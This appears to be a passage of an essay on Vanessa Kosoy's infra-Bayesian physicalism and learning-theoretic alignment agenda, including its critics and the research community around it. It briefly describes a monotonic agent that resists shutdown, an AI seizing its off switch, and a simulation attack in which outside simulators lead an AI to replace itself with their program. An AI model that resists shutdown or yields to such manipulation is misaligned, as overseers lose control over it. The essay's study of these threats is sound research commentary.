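| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent gains nothing by avoiding the red room, because it assumes it may be having that experience somewhere anyway. Death is the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, and Kosoy and Appel recognized that this would make such an agent harder to shut down.

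They called this odd and suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, that agents may never be certain that death is the end, or that perhaps people should accept the consequences. They also guessed that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would usually act well. It would err if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something worse, but they thought something else must already have gone terribly wrong by then.

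Kosoy told Filan that one attractive use of the principle is a preliminary account of quantum mechanics. In this account, every measurable quantity has a definite value with the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis does not specify how the values are correlated. The worst case is when the universe runs as few computations as possible. Kosoy believed this reproduces the ordinary predictions without many parallel worlds, though she had worked out the details only for simple cases.

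Matolcsi (2023), in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, argued that the defect lies in infra-Bayesianism itself. He assumes, as Kosoy does, that torturing many identical copies of a person is less than proportionally worse than torturing one. Suppose an agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it has not observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks are full of copies of the same torture. If badness grew with the square root of the number of copies and there were already 10^20, one more would be about one twenty-billionth as bad as the first. The agent does not suppose there are hidden ice creams, because they would be good, so it counts the child's ice cream in full and accepts the deal.

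Matolcsi noted that an ordinary Bayesian might also believe in a vast universe full of copies, but would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream. He strongly rejected the suggestion that a monotonic AI might be acceptable in practice.

Kosoy replied that monotonicity follows only if the hypotheses place no limit on what might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism places no such limit because the mathematics then behaves well as descriptions become more detailed. She conjectured that learning needs this good behavior but said nobody knew whether it did. Her reply answers the objection for infra-Bayesianism in general, because an agent may have narrower hypotheses, but not for the 2021 version of physicalism.

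*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) changes that version. Ogren is married to Kosoy and credits her with all the mathematics. The paper's "conservative" bridge transform keeps the possibilities from the original transform in which the physical facts determine as little as possible about computations, plus whatever consistency requires. If the lamp ignores the program, the agent can now conclude that the program is not running. The agent can therefore prefer that a computation not run, and may avoid simulating a suffering person in detail even to find something out. Ogren warns that this reluctance could interfere with learning.

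The change also has a mathematical drawback, which Ogren explains in a footnote. Ruling out possibilities in a hypothesis should never add new ones to the result, but with the conservative transform it can. Suppose there is one physical state and one program with two possible outputs. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the transform implies that the program is not running. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to the first output, the transform implies that the program is running, a possibility that the broader hypothesis had excluded.

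Kosoy and Appel had mentioned much the same fix in 2021. They called it an easy way to escape monotonicity and expected it to damage the ability to learn. Ogren doesn't show that this expectation was wrong, and he calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. His version removes the requirement that the agent treat every computation as harmless or good, but a hypothesis vague enough to allow torture inside quarks would still lead to Matolcsi's bargain.

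### Physicalist Superimitation

About a year after the 2021 article, Kosoy wrote that PreDCA, a protocol based on physicalism, was the most promising route to alignment she knew of. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames it Physicalist Superimitation and describes it as a hypothesized protocol by which an AI would reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

To do this, the AI has to find the user in the world. Under physicalism, the AI's hypotheses already specify which programs the universe runs, and a person can be one of those programs. The AI could therefore look for the user's program with the same test it uses to find its own.

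The AI then has to infer what the user wants. Kosoy and Appel define a measure of intelligence that could help, which compares a program's performance on a given loss function with that of policies drawn at random. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program, the program scores 10 bits. The AI could use this measure to look for loss functions on which the user's program scores highly. It would also have to favor simple goals, to rule out those that merely reward whatever the user does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that nobody can infer goals from behavior alone, but Kosoy disagrees.

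Finally, the AI adopts the user's loss function as its own. It isn't clear what this would mean for Cartesian agents, since a person's goals would be about what reaches their eyes and the AI's about what reaches its camera. Physicalist agents all have goals about the same thing, namely which programs run and what they output.

ALIGN announced that physicalism lays the groundwork for value learning that withstands perverse incentives, mesa-optimizers and misidentified boundaries. A perverse incentive might give the AI a reason to tamper with the signal it learns from. Mesa-optimizers are agents with their own goals that arise inside a trained system. An AI misidentifies a boundary if, for example, it mistakes part of the user's surroundings for the user. ALIGN also said the talk would cover simulation paradoxes, the most worrying of which Kosoy had already explained to Filan.

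Suppose that intelligent beings in another universe with simple physical laws want to influence ours. They simulate what our AI sees and write the results somewhere that is easy to describe in terms of their physics. The AI can now explain its observations by our universe with long bridge rules or by theirs with short ones. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, a Cartesian AI gives it 2^100 times as much weight and becomes practically certain that it is in a simulation. The simulators can then make the AI expect a catastrophe unless it replaces itself with a program of their choice. The AI replaces itself before it can observe that the catastrophe doesn't happen.

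A physicalist AI doesn't penalize hypotheses for the complexity of bridge rules, so the simulation hypothesis loses this enormous advantage. Kosoy and Appel say such attacks remain possible but should be easier to defend against. Kosoy also conjectures, though she had not proved it, that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree about that universe, which would prevent an AI from believing in a simulation when its user had no reason to.

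Many other steps are missing. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had not proved any regret bounds for physicalist agents, and Ogren still listed proving them as the main task in 2025. Without such bounds, nobody can show that the AI would learn its user's values from a realistic amount of data. In the 2021 article, Kosoy and Appel also left open which simplicity prior to use, how to define values in terms of physical theories that involve chance, and how to handle an agent that is unsure of its own goals, as any AI still learning what its user wants must be.

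Even if somebody proved all of this, Matolcsi would not want to build a sovereign AI, one that acts on its own authority to maximize some measure of value, because doing so would stake everything on a set of philosophical assumptions. Kosoy answered that she was suggesting research directions, not proposing to build such a system now. She thought research might eventually justify enough confidence in the assumptions, but that nobody was close to that in 2023.

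## What the talks and gatherings did for the research community

Kosoy's program has far more open problems than people working on them. In *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, an early appeal for students, she wrote that many problems were ready for someone to take up and that she was the only one working on them. By October 2026 she was leading a small research group. Talks and meetings contributed somewhat to that growth, but there is more evidence for the contribution of written work, mentoring and grants.

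In Kosoy's own career, the effects of the gatherings are hard to separate from those of her writing. She told Petillo that her posts brought invitations to workshops, that MIRI then offered to pay her, and that a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her do research full time. The workshops may well have helped MIRI get to know her, but her writing came first.

### Why the theory needed teachers

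Even sympathetic experts found Kosoy's ideas hard to follow. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes (2021) admired her work but had trouble understanding her point of view. He attributed this partly to how the ideas had been taught and partly to some real disagreements.

Byrnes starts from an algorithm that might grow into a general AI and asks how to make it safe, while Kosoy starts from a precise criterion for safe behavior and looks for algorithms that provably meet it. If the criterion is good, an AI that seizes control of its off switch will score badly on it. A proof that the AI scores well therefore rules out this behavior, and researchers don't have to address it separately. Byrnes doubted that this would work. He expected a capable AI to actively plan how to improve its own model of the world, so researchers would have to rule out such failures before they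 could prove anything about its score.

Talking to Kosoy cleared up some misunderstandings. One of her algorithms avoids irreversible mistakes by handing some decisions to a human. Byrnes wrote that it otherwise takes only actions it has seen the human take. Kosoy corrected him, saying that it takes only actions it is fairly confident the human could take in the present situation. This lets it generalize, whereas the agent Byrnes described would have to watch the human in every situation it might meet. Byrnes included her replies in his article.

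Abram Demski (2022), in *[Closed] Job Offering*, looked for a mathematician to explain infra-Bayesianism to others. He thought the theory was promising because it can limit how badly an agent decides, whereas logical induction's guarantees are mainly about how well an agent predicts. But he had spoken to several people who gave up on the posts, and he suspected that almost everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three, returned to his notes more than once, and still could not apply the ideas with confidence.

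The comments on the job offer are the best evidence that a spoken explanation reached people the posts had lost, though this evidence comes from only three readers. One thought Filan's 2021 interview with Kosoy was the first thing on the subject that hadn't put them off. Another searched for videos about "inframeasure theory", the mathematics behind infra-Bayesianism, and found none. A third asked whether Kosoy or Appel could record a talk, since people often explain things differently, and perhaps better, at a whiteboard.

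A later comment confirms that someone got the job and produced some work. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject includes a set of exercises and a beginner-friendly video series from September 2022, but doesn't connect either to the job. The video series has 140 points from reader votes, compared with 111 for the original introduction.

The problem remained in March 2023, when John Wentworth, who later led a track at ILIAD, offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. He suspected that it was an ordinary game between an agent and an adversary, expressed in needlessly abstract mathematics. Kosoy had told him in person that this view basically works. Others added $980 to the prize. Nobody wrote quite what Wentworth had asked for, but he paid Matolcsi $1,110, three quarters of the money, for an explanation without any mathematics, which he called the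 best conceptual account he had seen.

### What came of the teaching

Kosoy's first attempt at mentoring failed. She set aside about four hours a week and accepted three of the sixteen people who wrote to her, but all three dropped out within a few months. She could not tell whether she was a poor mentor, had chosen the wrong people, had no suitable candidates or was unlucky. By then she was working with a collaborator who had "arrived in a different way".

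MATS worked better, perhaps because it had stricter entry requirements. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page describes the ideal candidate as someone who has already proved difficult original theorems, and applicants also had to solve a set of mathematical problems. Scholars met Kosoy in a weekly one-hour group video call, asked her questions in a shared chat and got detailed comments on their drafts.

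In *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023), Kosoy linked to three pieces of work by scholars from the winter 2022 cohort and wrote that the most impressive example was still unpublished. She also mentioned, without giving a name, that one scholar from that cohort had since taken a long-term position working on the agenda. This may have been Gergely Szucs, who published a post from a MATS research sprint in February 2023 and was still working with her two years later.

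MATS also trained Matolcsi, the research program's most thorough critic. He published his two reviews of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023, and his prize-winning explanation and his critique of the monotonicity principle that April. The MATS page refers prospective students to one of the reviews. Mentoring gave him a deep understanding of the theory but did not make him want to work on it.

Kosoy also planned to bring researchers to Israel for a short internship, but she postponed it indefinitely because of the war. In November 2023, she published a reading list because more and more people were asking her for one. It ranges from textbooks on probability and computational complexity to papers on regret bounds.

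The 2025 learning theory course was meant to supply part of that background, and it grew out of a summer workshop on AI safety in 2024. Gergely Szucs and Kōshin (2025) explained in *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course* that Szucs had written a set of problems for the workshop, and that by the time it ended, the organizers had decided to teach people enough to solve them. They did not name the workshop, so it may not have been ILIAD, which met at the end of that summer.

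Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford, was to give the lectures by video call. The plan for each of the six weeks was a one-hour lecture, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems. Applicants had to submit solutions to two entry questions. Participants paid $200 and got back $25 for each week they attended and another $50 for finishing, so the course was free for anyone who completed it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, paid for the refunds.

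The organizers called the number of applications very promising but did not publish how many people took part in the course or finished it. No later research is known to have come from the participants, and by October 2025 there were no plans to run the course again.

Gelb's series has had a more visible effect. Between May and December 2025 she published five articles that start with the weaknesses of Bayesian learning, cover reinforcement learning and credal sets, and end with Newcomb's problem. LessWrong's estimated reading times are 7 to 22 minutes per article, whereas two of Appel's posts take more than an hour each. Gelb also moved most of the proofs into separate posts, so readers can follow the argument without them. The article on Newcomb's problem is one of the few later works that clearly draw on a talk, in this case Kosoy's video lecture.

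Others have since built on her articles, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) cite in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, along with posts by Kosoy and Appel. The fourteen equal first authors turned the theory into a working program for simple problems in which the agent's actions don't change the state of the world. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learners and took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. They did this work in SPAR, another research mentoring program, under Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago, not Kosoy. The ideas apparently reached this new group through written work.

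### What the conferences added

ILIAD's most easily counted output is the first issue of its proceedings, which contains nine workshop papers. *Proceedings of ILIAD* does not give their titles, so it is unclear whether any of them concern infra-Bayesianism. Even a paper that did would not show much about the conference's influence, since its authors could have started the work long before the conference. The organizers took more than eight months to publish the papers and assigned reviewers at random, often to papers outside their expertise.

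The most important effects of a conference may come from conversations, which nobody counts. The participant's essay about the 2025 meeting at Carnegie Mellon describes one in detail. The writer gave much the same talk as in the previous year and then discussed it with Garrabrant. This discussion seemed more concrete and useful than their earlier, similar ones, and the writer developed its ideas into a paper for the second ILIAD. Garrabrant later explained that he had meant something significantly different, but the writer found both versions interesting.

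There is no known account of a conversation with Kosoy at a conference changing someone's research in this way. Wentworth's recollection comes closest, but in it she only confirmed a view of infra-Bayesianism that he later asked others to write up. The essay does mention Appel, whose work on decision theory the writer thought was related to their own.

Kosoy also knew several of the people around ILIAD before it took place. In April 2023, more than a year before the conference, she thanked Wentworth, Demski, Byrnes, Filan and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped organize ILIAD, for reviewing a draft of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Her place on the list of speakers may therefore have resulted from these connections, so it is weak evidence that the conference created them.

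ILIAD has since grown beyond an annual meeting. On his LessWrong profile, Gietelink Oldenziel has announced three new cohorts of an Iliad Fellowship meant to bring people into alignment research quickly. Some fellows might take up Kosoy's research problems, but there is no evidence yet that any have.

### CORAL and the people working on the program now

Kosoy now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and directs AI research at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), where Szucs also worked at the time of the course. She is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, where she does the same research as for the two organizations.

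In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated proposal on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year. CORAL's team then consisted of Kosoy and Appel. They were working on three subjects:

- compositional learning theory, which asks how learners can save data and computation by exploiting the way complicated things are built from simpler parts, and which might explain why deep learning works;
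- metacognitive agents, which Kosoy hopes will explain symbolic reasoning, uncertainty about mathematics and how to avoid traps;
- groups of agents that learn about one another.

The last of these brings back the problem of realizability. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If Alice uses a strategy from inside the class, Bob may need one from outside it, and then Alice's assumption about Bob is false. Kosoy hopes that infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can leave part of the other player's behavior unspecified, will avoid this problem.

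The proposal raised $0, though Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year. That money came from ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. In *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), Kosoy proposed to pay two to four people to work with her over the summer, with weekly calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She described the interest as modest and later canceled the mentorship program for lack of funding.

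Vinayak Pathak, one of those who asked about it, wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application, and Kosoy added some examples to her post. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a special case of her bandit problem and shows that several slightly more general cases are probably intractable. The paper lists Pathak as a member of CORAL, so the group seems to have found another researcher.

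Pathak did not need Kosoy's lectures to learn the field. ML Anthology's *Pathak, Vinayak* lists papers on learning theory at major conferences from 2020 onward. It also lists a 2026 paper on interpreting language models, written with Jesse Hoogland, who led ILIAD's track on singular learning theory. Pathak may have met Kosoy through mutual acquaintances or at an event, but their earliest known contact is the exchange under her post.

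Kosoy, Appel and Pathak are the only people known to be working at CORAL. Szucs was still working on the agenda in early 2025, and Ogren and Gelb both published on it that year. Nobody has described a talk as the reason they joined. Talks helped some readers understand the theory, and a workshop led to the course, but most people also need an income to use that understanding in research. Kosoy went full time only when a grant allowed it, and a summer program that would have trained several newcomers never started because there was no money to pay them.
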